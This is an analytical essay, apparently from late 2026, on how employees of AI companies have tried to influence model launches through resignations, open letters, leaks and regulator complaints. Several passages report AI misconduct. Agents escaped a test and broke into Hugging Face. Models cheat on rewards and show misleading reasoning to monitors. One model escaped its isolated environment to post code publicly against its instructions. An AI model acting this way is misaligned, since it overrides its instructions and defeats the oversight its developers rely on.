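He had set out his position at greater length the day before. AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed three steps:

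1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

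Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He agreed with Coxon about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban and doubted that private companies should decide, whereas Amodei offered to let outsiders watch while Anthropic continued its work.

Other company heads soon made similar statements. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might adjust its pace, perhaps together with other developers, though some might refuse. It also reported that Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become normal until the industry had shared safety standards.

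### What was already under way

The companies had been moving in this direction all summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) shows this, and it appeared nearly six weeks before Coxon resigned. His resignation therefore may not have prompted these statements, although they came within days of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
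| July 21 | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models |
| Late July | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies ask the US government to help develop ways of slowing progress; Altman says he has discussed the "need" with White House officials |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 9 | Hubinger agrees with him in public; Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joins its board |
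| September 11 | Bloomberg reports Altman's remarks to staff |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his essay |

Amodei, Pachocki and Leike signed the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Amodei took the title of his essay from it. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying in July that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. The executives had thus accepted the principle of a slowdown while Coxon was still at Anthropic.

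Amodei's two stated reasons also predate the resignation. One was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. His account isn't conclusive, since a chief executive might prefer not to credit a former employee, but the earlier events support it.

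Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's thread, but companies do not usually choose a director overnight, so the thread probably did not prompt his appointment. Gibson also lists the Astra delay among the week's signs of caution, although OpenAI had announced it a month earlier.

Coxon's thread did have some effects. Hubinger replied to him by name, and probably would not have put a figure on the risk of human extinction that week without the thread. Amodei's answer to CNN was also about Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders called colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers, but he was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

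Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, a real change in company policy, is the hardest part to judge. Four days is long enough to write an essay but seems short for a company to agree to let outsiders inspect its training methods, so Anthropic had probably been considering the idea beforehand. The resignation could still have brought the announcement forward or made it harder to weaken. A draft of the essay from before September 8, or earlier correspondence with evaluators about access, would help settle this.

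The executives also had commercial reasons to like a coordinated slowdown. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gives up less than its rivals if everyone slows down. OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because of demand for Astra, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Slower development might have freed some capacity for existing paying customers.

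By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had started to host outside assessors. Amodei was proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Within three months the industry had adopted some new oversight, most of it of kinds its leaders had favoured before or soon after the resignation. Coxon had not obtained the ban he had raised.

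### Whether such warnings are marketing

Many people suspected that the alarm was good for business, because a product that might end the world must be extremely powerful, and investors may pay more for a share of it. Anthropic was weeks away from a public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing.

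Coxon had denied in the thread that this was a marketing stunt, and his denial was unusually credible because he had left before any of his shares vested. He told Mills that Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, and that he had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He could have waited two more months, given the same warning and kept the shares. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

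Paddo, citing the Daily Caller, dates Coxon's arrival to July, which would make his time at Anthropic less than four months. On either account, he left before he owned the shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in the industry, but he had accused OpenAI in the same sentence as Anthropic.

His answer addresses only his own motives. The warning may still have helped Anthropic, since a sincere alarm can also make a product look impressive. His answer also doesn't cover Hubinger and Amodei, who stayed. The marketing explanation is also weak in Hubinger's case, because a company about to sell shares gains little when its own alignment lead announces that it has no plan for controlling what it is building. Amodei's essay is easier to read as advertising, because he presented Anthropic as the company that was willing to go first. The best check on that suspicion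 is whether Anthropic gives the evaluators the access it promised, even when they find something embarrassing.

### Robinson, October 2026

David Robinson had been much closer to launch decisions than Coxon. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3.

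Robinson objected to how OpenAI works. The company had "thrived by trial and error", he wrote, by releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) records his view that this could not continue, because the method guarantees occasional failures and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

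His job had been to document OpenAI's safety procedures. He thought the company rushed from one release to the next with too little room for care, and that new rules and laws would not be enough to fix the culture. He did not single out any launch as reckless or accuse his former colleagues of bad faith, and described them as smart people who worked hard and tried to make good choices.

The launch at stake that week was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had already shelved after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The cancellation came before Robinson published his essay, so it can't have been a response to it. Robinson or his colleagues might have argued for it inside the company, or executives might have known that he was about to leave, but no public evidence connects his resignation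 to the decision. If anything, the cancellation weakens his argument, since it shows the company refusing to ship a model. Robinson could reply that one good decision doesn't show that the company has a careful culture.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. A spokesperson added that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The resignation followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, though Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch had reported no link between the two.

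Two months after the essay, the clearest change at OpenAI was the arrival of outside assessors in November. They may provide some of the protection against human error that Robinson had asked for. But Altman had backed Amodei's plan, which started with embedded evaluators, before Robinson resigned. Robinson mainly wanted the company to plan slowly and expect its own staff to make mistakes, which would be harder to verify. An outsider could look for longer gaps between the end of testing and release, or for more launches that OpenAI postponed before a test had failed.

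## Criticism and collective threats by staff who stay

Robinson, Coxon and Leike explained themselves publicly after they had left, when they could no longer threaten to resign. The strongest threat on record at an AI company came from current employees. On November 20, 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, employees circulated a letter warning that they might resign and join Microsoft. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that 747 of the company's 770 staff had signed by the end of the day. Altman got his job back within days.

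### OpenAI's staff against its board

The signers wanted the three directors who still supported Altman's dismissal to reverse it and resign. They called the board "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). A fourth director, Ilya Sutskever, had helped remove Altman but regretted it and signed too. Late on November 21, the company announced Altman's return. Two of the three directors left and the third, Adam D'Angelo, joined the new board, so the staff got nearly everything they had asked for.

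The number of signatories explains much of this. A company that loses 97% of its staff can barely operate, so the loss the board faced, *L* in the earlier inequality, was close to the value of the whole company. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* cites reports that the letter started with around 500 signatures, which in Granovetter's terms was enough to meet almost anyone's threshold. Executives also signed, so employees had little reason to fear annoying their managers.

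Staff could also have moved to Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them. Altman was reinstated after that offer, as Piedmont Exedra recounted when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in a 2026 trial about OpenAI's history.

Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The sale was due to end in early December, so the dispute had something like a deadline. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead, and staff had until January 5 to decide whether to take part, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023).

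Many signers did not want to work for Microsoft, which they thought was slow and bureaucratic, and moving there could have meant losing the share sale. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays reporting by Business Insider, suggests that the threat was partly a bluff. But the board had so much to lose that it would have had reason to give way even if it thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the staff would leave.

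The threat could still have failed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the signers alleged that the directors had said letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A non-profit board that believed this would have put *L* near zero. That estimate would probably have been wrong, because the same people would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority over them.

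Nobody in this dispute asked OpenAI to release or hold back a model, so the letter matters to launch decisions mainly as a precedent. The directors had a formal right to dismiss the chief executive, the strongest check on him in the company, and the staff undid their decision in less than a week. A board that tried to stop a popular launch could face a similar letter. Staff can use informal leverage to override a formal right as well as to make up for lacking one, and in this case most of that leverage belonged to people who wanted the company to carry on as before.

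### Maven and Dragonfly

Google's staff won two disputes in 2018, though far fewer than half of them took part. The first was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. They wanted Google to cancel its contract and promise never to build technology for war.

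In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles, pledging not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates accepted international norms. According to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year.

The petitioners were about 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their case was helped by how little revenue Google stood to lose at first. Emails that The Intercept published in 2018 show that Google's sales staff expected Maven to bring in about $15 million a year initially, although they hoped for $250 million later. The staff also won less than people often remember. Google completed the existing contract, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. In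 February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

Dragonfly, a censored search app for China, is a closer parallel to an AI launch because staff objected before Google had released it. Most employees first heard of it from The Intercept in August 2018. About 1,400 of them signed a letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical reviews. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned. In November several hundred employees signed a public demand that Google cancel the project, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had done so.

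The staff had powerful allies, including the US vice-president, Mike Pence, who had publicly called on Google to end the project. But a few privacy reviewers at Google, whose job was to approve the use of data, may have done more than the petition to set back the launch, and they did so without threatening to leave. The Intercept reported in December 2018 that the engineers had been studying search queries from a Chinese website Google owned, without telling the reviewers. After the reviewers complained, the engineers lost access to the data, which they needed to build the app.

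### Leaving as a group, and asking for the right to speak

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company with several colleagues after disagreements about its direction. Seven former employees founded Anthropic the next year. They published no demands when they left. OpenAI kept releasing new models, so there is no visible sign that their exit slowed a launch.

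The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic gained control over their own launches. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude working in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but did not release it until March 2023. Amodei has said that the company held it back partly to avoid starting a race. But the founders had also created a rival to OpenAI, which gave both companies more to lose by waiting. Their departures may even have helped Altman in 2023, since some of the people most likely to side with a cautious board had left three years earlier.

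The "Right to Warn" letter of June 4, 2024 was a much smaller effort. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed it, with two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks;
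- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Platformer complained that the group called the company reckless but gave few details. That complaint fairly describes a weak threat, though the signers could reply that they gave few details because of the contracts they objected to. OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from non-disparagement terms the month before the letter, after the reports about its exit agreements, and it published a policy on raising concerns that October. The letter may have encouraged the policy, but it did not ask the company to change any launch.

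### The military letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the same demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on February 27. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10.

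OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left. Altman then apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Staff pressure seems to have led to added limits, but customers were protesting at the same time, and losing subscribers may have worried the company more.

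Google's case is better documented because Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, published an account of trying to build leverage there. He reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that a few hard-to-replace people would matter much more. The most valuable was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped he would tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he could not stay if the company signed a contract without limits.

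Turner went about it much as Schelling might have advised. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, so that Dean would not feel alone, and found several senior employees who indicated they would back him. He also spent holidays writing a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body. If Pichai asked what it would take to keep Dean, Dean could then make a specific request and would be harder to satisfy with a vague promise.

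With Turner's encouragement, Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner quotes a March 18 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the brief added to their concern. Officials were thus still allowing for a staff revolt eight years after the last one. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence that the prospect of a revolt influences decisions, although here the customer hesitated rather than Google.

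On April 27, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on a new letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. About 600 people signed it, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. The same day, news broke that Google had already agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract says Google's technology should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

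Turner concludes from the Pentagon deal's weak terms that Dean probably never threatened to resign. That is possible, but Dean could also have made the threat and failed to get stronger ones. Turner resigned. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues. Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure to the deal.

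Former and current employees gave Nolan several reasons why staff had less leverage than in 2018. Layoffs had made jobs less secure, and managers hoped that AI would replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Some staff did not know about the deal, let alone the letter. Google also had much more to lose by refusing. The Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused similar terms, and several of Google's competitors had already accepted them.

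Some DeepMind staff in Britain have since turned to a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% backed a bid for recognition in a vote of Communication Workers Union members there. Recognition would cover about 1,000 staff. The members want Google to restore its old weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Their campaign includes plans for research strikes, which staff could repeat, unlike a resignation, and which would stop their work on products such as Gemini.

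Talks with Google failed, and on November 12 two unions asked a government committee to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. Even if the unions win, British law will require Google to bargain with them only over pay, hours and holidays, so staff would have to persuade it to discuss military contracts or release dates. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, had already resigned in October over Google's military work, Biddle reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

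### Criticism of a launch: Sora 2

Current employees rarely criticise a particular release under their own names, but some did when OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2 on September 30, 2025. The model came with a TikTok-like app in which all the videos were AI-generated. John Hallman, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that "AI-based feeds are scary" and that he had felt some concern when he learned of the release. He added that the team had done the best job it could. Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, felt a similar mix of worry and excitement. He thought it was too early for the company to congratulate itself on avoiding the faults of other social media, according to Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push*.

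Neither of them asked OpenAI to delay, restrict or withdraw the app, and the release went ahead unchanged. KnowTechie reported that Altman defended it and argued that OpenAI needed money for its research. The company had already admitted to much the same worries as its researchers when it listed doomscrolling, addiction and isolation among its concerns at the launch (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*).

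OpenAI did change Sora within weeks when outsiders objected. It promised copyright owners more control over the use of their characters, and it blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. These outsiders made specific requests and might have sued. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora, according to a notice dated April 26, 2026 on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025), but that was nearly seven months after the posts, and nothing public suggests the posts were the reason.

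### Conditions for success, and whether safety staff can meet them

The table compares the four largest campaigns. The percentages for Google are shares of Alphabet's total staff, which had grown to roughly 190,000 by the end of 2025.

| Campaign | Share of staff who signed | Main demand | Cost of giving way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | 97% | Altman back, directors out | The board's authority | Staff got nearly all of it |
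| Maven, 2018 | About 5% | End the contract | A small contract, with hopes of growth | Google did not renew |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | Under 2% | Openness, then cancellation | A return to the Chinese market | Google cancelled |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | About 0.3% | No classified work | Government business and possible retaliation | Google signed |

The share of staff who signed falls from the top row to the bottom, but it can't fully explain the outcomes, since fewer than 2% of staff opposed Dragonfly and Google still cancelled it. In all three successes, someone in charge could grant a specific demand, and something besides the signatures had made refusing harder. OpenAI's board faced Microsoft's offer and angry investors, and Google faced politicians over Dragonfly and public criticism over Maven. In 2026, outside pressure on Google mostly favored refusing. Four campaigns are too few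 to prove a rule, and quieter successes may have depended on other things.

Safety staff can easily make a specific demand, because they know which test a model has failed and can ask the company to hold the model until it passes. The signers of Right to Warn and the Sora critics made no such demand, so their lack of effect on launches is weak evidence of what a precise request could achieve. A company would also often give up less by testing for a few more weeks, or by releasing to fewer users, than Google gave up in China.

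Safety staff are at a disadvantage in making collective threats because there are few of them. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's AGI safety group had shrunk from about 30 people to 16, in a company of well over 1,000. Even the original 30 were a smaller share of the company than the Maven petitioners were of Google. Safety staff would need engineers and product staff to join them, and those colleagues have reasons not to.

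Money is one of the strongest influences on whether staff join a collective threat. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could protect their share sale by signing. That financial interest helped produce 747 signatures for Altman, but it would probably discourage staff from signing a letter that asked to delay a flagship model, because a delay may make their shares worth less. Safety staff might overcome this if they could show that a bad accident would cost shareholders more than a delay.

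Outside pressure is also hard to arrange before a launch, since customers and politicians seldom know what a company is about to release. The Maven and Dragonfly protests had time to grow because the work went on for months after it became public. The public may not learn of a new model's danger until the day the company releases it.

The Dragonfly privacy reviewers may be a better example for safety staff than the petitioners. There were few of them, but they had a recognised right to review something the project depended on. Safety teams write the risk assessments that their companies have publicly promised. If they refuse to call a model safe, executives must persuade them, find someone else to write the assessment or release the model against a written objection. Google's ethics review seems to have had some of this power in 2026. Turner credits it with stopping a bid for a drone contract,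 although he and hundreds of colleagues could not stop the Pentagon deal. This leverage would be weaker at OpenAI, where leadership can decide without its safety advisers.

### Whether open criticism means conflict

All this assumes that staff who criticise a company are struggling against it, but their posts could also be a sign of health. Barak and Hallman said publicly that a new product worried them and kept working at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger sided with Coxon, and Anthropic's chief executive then largely did the same. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which executives also signed, did not ask any company to slow down. On this view, managers and researchers mostly agree, and staff who can object early don't need to threaten anyone.

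The Sora posts fit this view well. Hallman's praise for the design team suggests that colleagues had dealt with some of his worries before the launch. If so, the public saw only the concern that remained, and it would be a mistake to count the posts as failed protests.

But a company can also tolerate criticism because it changes nothing. Hallman, Barak and Hubinger did not ask their employers to hold back a particular model, so we can't tell from their cases what happens to someone who does. People with stronger complaints have tended to hide their names, as the signatories who still worked at OpenAI did in the Right to Warn letter. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release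 their most powerful models, and that some feared executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Staff and executives may therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about a launch. Better evidence would be cases where researchers publicly asked for a named model to be delayed, kept their jobs and influence, and sometimes got the delay.

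## Leaks to the press and complaints to regulators

Staff who want to make an objection public without signing it or giving up their jobs can take it to a reporter. Somebody did this with emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. In July 2026, months after the warning, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The New York Times, which had seen the emails, reported the exchange on September 29. The Straits Times also ran the story, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

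### How a leak differs from a resignation

Outsiders have less reason to believe leakers than people who resign, because leakers lose nothing unless the company catches them. Leakers therefore need documents or other witnesses. Documents can be better evidence than a resignation letter. The OpenAI emails show that executives knew about a specific problem and what they put ahead of it, whereas Leike, Sharma and Coxon named no launch that their companies should have stopped. Leakers also keep their jobs, so they can learn of a launch before it happens and go back to the reporter if nothing changes.

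But outsiders can't question an anonymous source the way Axios questioned Coxon. Only the reporter can, and the answers may not appear in print. Sources also choose which documents to hand over, and reporters choose which to publish. A warning makes a much better story once the danger has arrived. OpenAI's staff have presumably sent executives plenty of warnings about dangers that never arrived, and nobody has leaked those, so readers may overestimate how often internal critics are right.

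Leaks often follow a manager's refusal to act on an employee's internal objection. The employee or a colleague contacts a reporter, who looks for confirmation and asks the company for comment. Executives can still change the plan at that point and present the change as their own idea, and outsiders would probably never learn that the reporter's call prompted it. After the story is published, customers may cancel, investors may worry about lawsuits and lawmakers may demand answers, but these reactions take weeks or months. Dragonfly's opponents had that much time because the leak came while Google was still building the app.

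The OpenAI emails came out after the tests and the attack, too late to affect the decision they concerned. OpenAI had also begun to respond to its security problems before the story appeared. In August, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security, according to one of the sources in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

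### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

In June 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements with its staff to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They chose the SEC because it runs a whistleblower programme and has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI had:

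- made staff waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation;
- required them to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities;
- forbidden them to disparage the company, with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to obtain every OpenAI agreement with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees that they could report violations anonymously.

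On July 1 the whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about the confidential complaint, and Congress received a copy. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the Post, which published its report on July 13. The day before, the Post had reported employees' claims that OpenAI had rushed the testing of GPT-4o.

Lawmakers were the first to visibly pressure OpenAI. Members of the US Senate asked the company to confirm by August 13 that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Grassley's staff spoke to the company twice in July. On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations.

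OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had answered the other senators the day before. NDTV (2024) reported that he promised the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Altman added that OpenAI was arranging to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model.

Most of the promise about contracts was not new, because OpenAI had started releasing former staff from these terms in May. Kwon's letter made that change a written commitment to senators, which would be more embarrassing to break. The Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

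The complaint concerned contracts that staff had already signed, so no launch was at stake. The SEC can punish a company for silencing its employees, but it cannot block a model's release on safety grounds. Early access for government testers could affect later launches. However, the senators had also asked about OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research, and the GPT-4o story was recent, so the complaint deserves only part of the credit.

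### Shortened tests before o3

A leak about safety testing at OpenAI reached the press just before a launch in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testers' time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months. Testers of o3, an unreleased reasoning model, had only days, and they described less thorough work and too few resources (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

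Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reports that one person testing o3 called the schedule "reckless". A former member of OpenAI's technical staff objected that the company tested earlier versions of a model, called "checkpoints", and then released a different version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company under his own name. OpenAI had committed to testing specially customised versions of its models to show how much help a determined attacker could get, and Adler suspected that it was not doing so for its most advanced ones.

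OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, five days after the Financial Times story, with no visible delay. It had also just revised its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2025) covered the same day. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the revised framework. The leak probably did not cause the revision, since a company is unlikely to write such a document in a few days. But the new framework gave OpenAI something to cite when reporters asked how long it had tested o3.

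OpenAI spent six months testing one model and a few days testing the other, but testing time is a poor measure of how well it tested them. Automated tests run faster, and staff who have tested several models may need less time for the next. The testers' judgement that they used to be more thorough is better evidence. But they did not identify a dangerous ability that the tests had missed, so executives had no specific fault to fix before the launch. Adler's criticism was easier to check, because OpenAI could have answered it by publishing the results of the tests he asked about.

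Short testing periods also make leaks less useful. If testers have only a few days with a model, a reporter has about as long to find a second source and publish before the release.

### Models that staff think may never be safe to release

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported in Axios on a much larger disagreement over whether OpenAI and Anthropic can safely release their most powerful models at all. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far more capable than anything on the market and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

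They gave two technical reasons. The first is that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models now show less of it, and some have produced misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them.

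Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists the three options staff were debating. Each option would leave different risks in place and cost the companies a different amount.

| Option | Risk it would reduce | Risk that would remain | Cost to the company |
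|---|---|---|---|
| Keep future frontier models for internal use | Misuse by customers | Escape, theft and misuse by insiders | All sales of those models |
| Sell narrower products, for instance for science or mathematics, with limited outside access | Most misuse by the public | The same internal risks, and some misuse through the products | Some sales |
| Stop training more powerful models | Dangers from their successors | Dangers from models that already exist, and from rivals that continue | Possibly its lead over competitors |

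Executives would probably accept narrower products most readily, because they could still charge for them. Staff who want training to end are asking for far more than the delays safety teams usually propose. These differences weaken the critics as a group, since a company could adopt the cheapest option, satisfy some of them and leave too few others to threaten it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. Neither company denied that its staff were having the debate, and both pointed to precautions they had already taken.

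This disclosure came before the companies had decided what to do with the models. When the story appeared, neither had announced a permanent end to public releases, and by early December neither had announced a choice among the three options. The companies were already limiting access to some models because of the models' cybersecurity abilities, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). OpenAI had also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, two months before the Axios report.

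Within a week of the story, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)). The proposal left the exact thresholds open and did not decide what would happen to any model. The leak is unlikely to have inspired it, because Mills's report quotes Altman praising an earlier version by OpenAI's chief scientist.

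The companies could not easily dismiss a story with so many sources as one unhappy employee's complaint, and their own published accounts of security incidents support the part about control. The claim about "many employees" is weaker because it gives no share of the staff, and the most worried employees had the most reason to talk.

The story also gave outsiders little to act on, because it concerned a whole class of future models rather than a scheduled launch. Anthropic's shares fell below the price of its recent public offering in early trading that day, according to Faisal, but nothing shows that the story caused the drop.

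### Why cancelling a launch does not stop internal use

A decision not to release a model restricts outsiders, but employees can still use it to write code and run experiments, often as an agent with access to the company's systems. OpenAI later described the system that broke into Hugging Face as a research prototype for internal use only, so refusing to sell it would not have prevented the attack. In another case that Faisal recounts, an OpenAI model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated test environment and then posted a proposed code change publicly on GitHub.

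Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from using it as customers, but the model can still misbehave and outsiders can still try to steal it. If it also helps researchers build a stronger successor, that successor may arrive before anyone knows how to control the current model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for each stage. Staff isolate models during research, test their alignment and watch them closely during internal use, and guard against large-scale misuse after release. The Hugging Face attack had shown that isolation alone was not enough. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools, and that it paused some training and evaluation of its most capable models.

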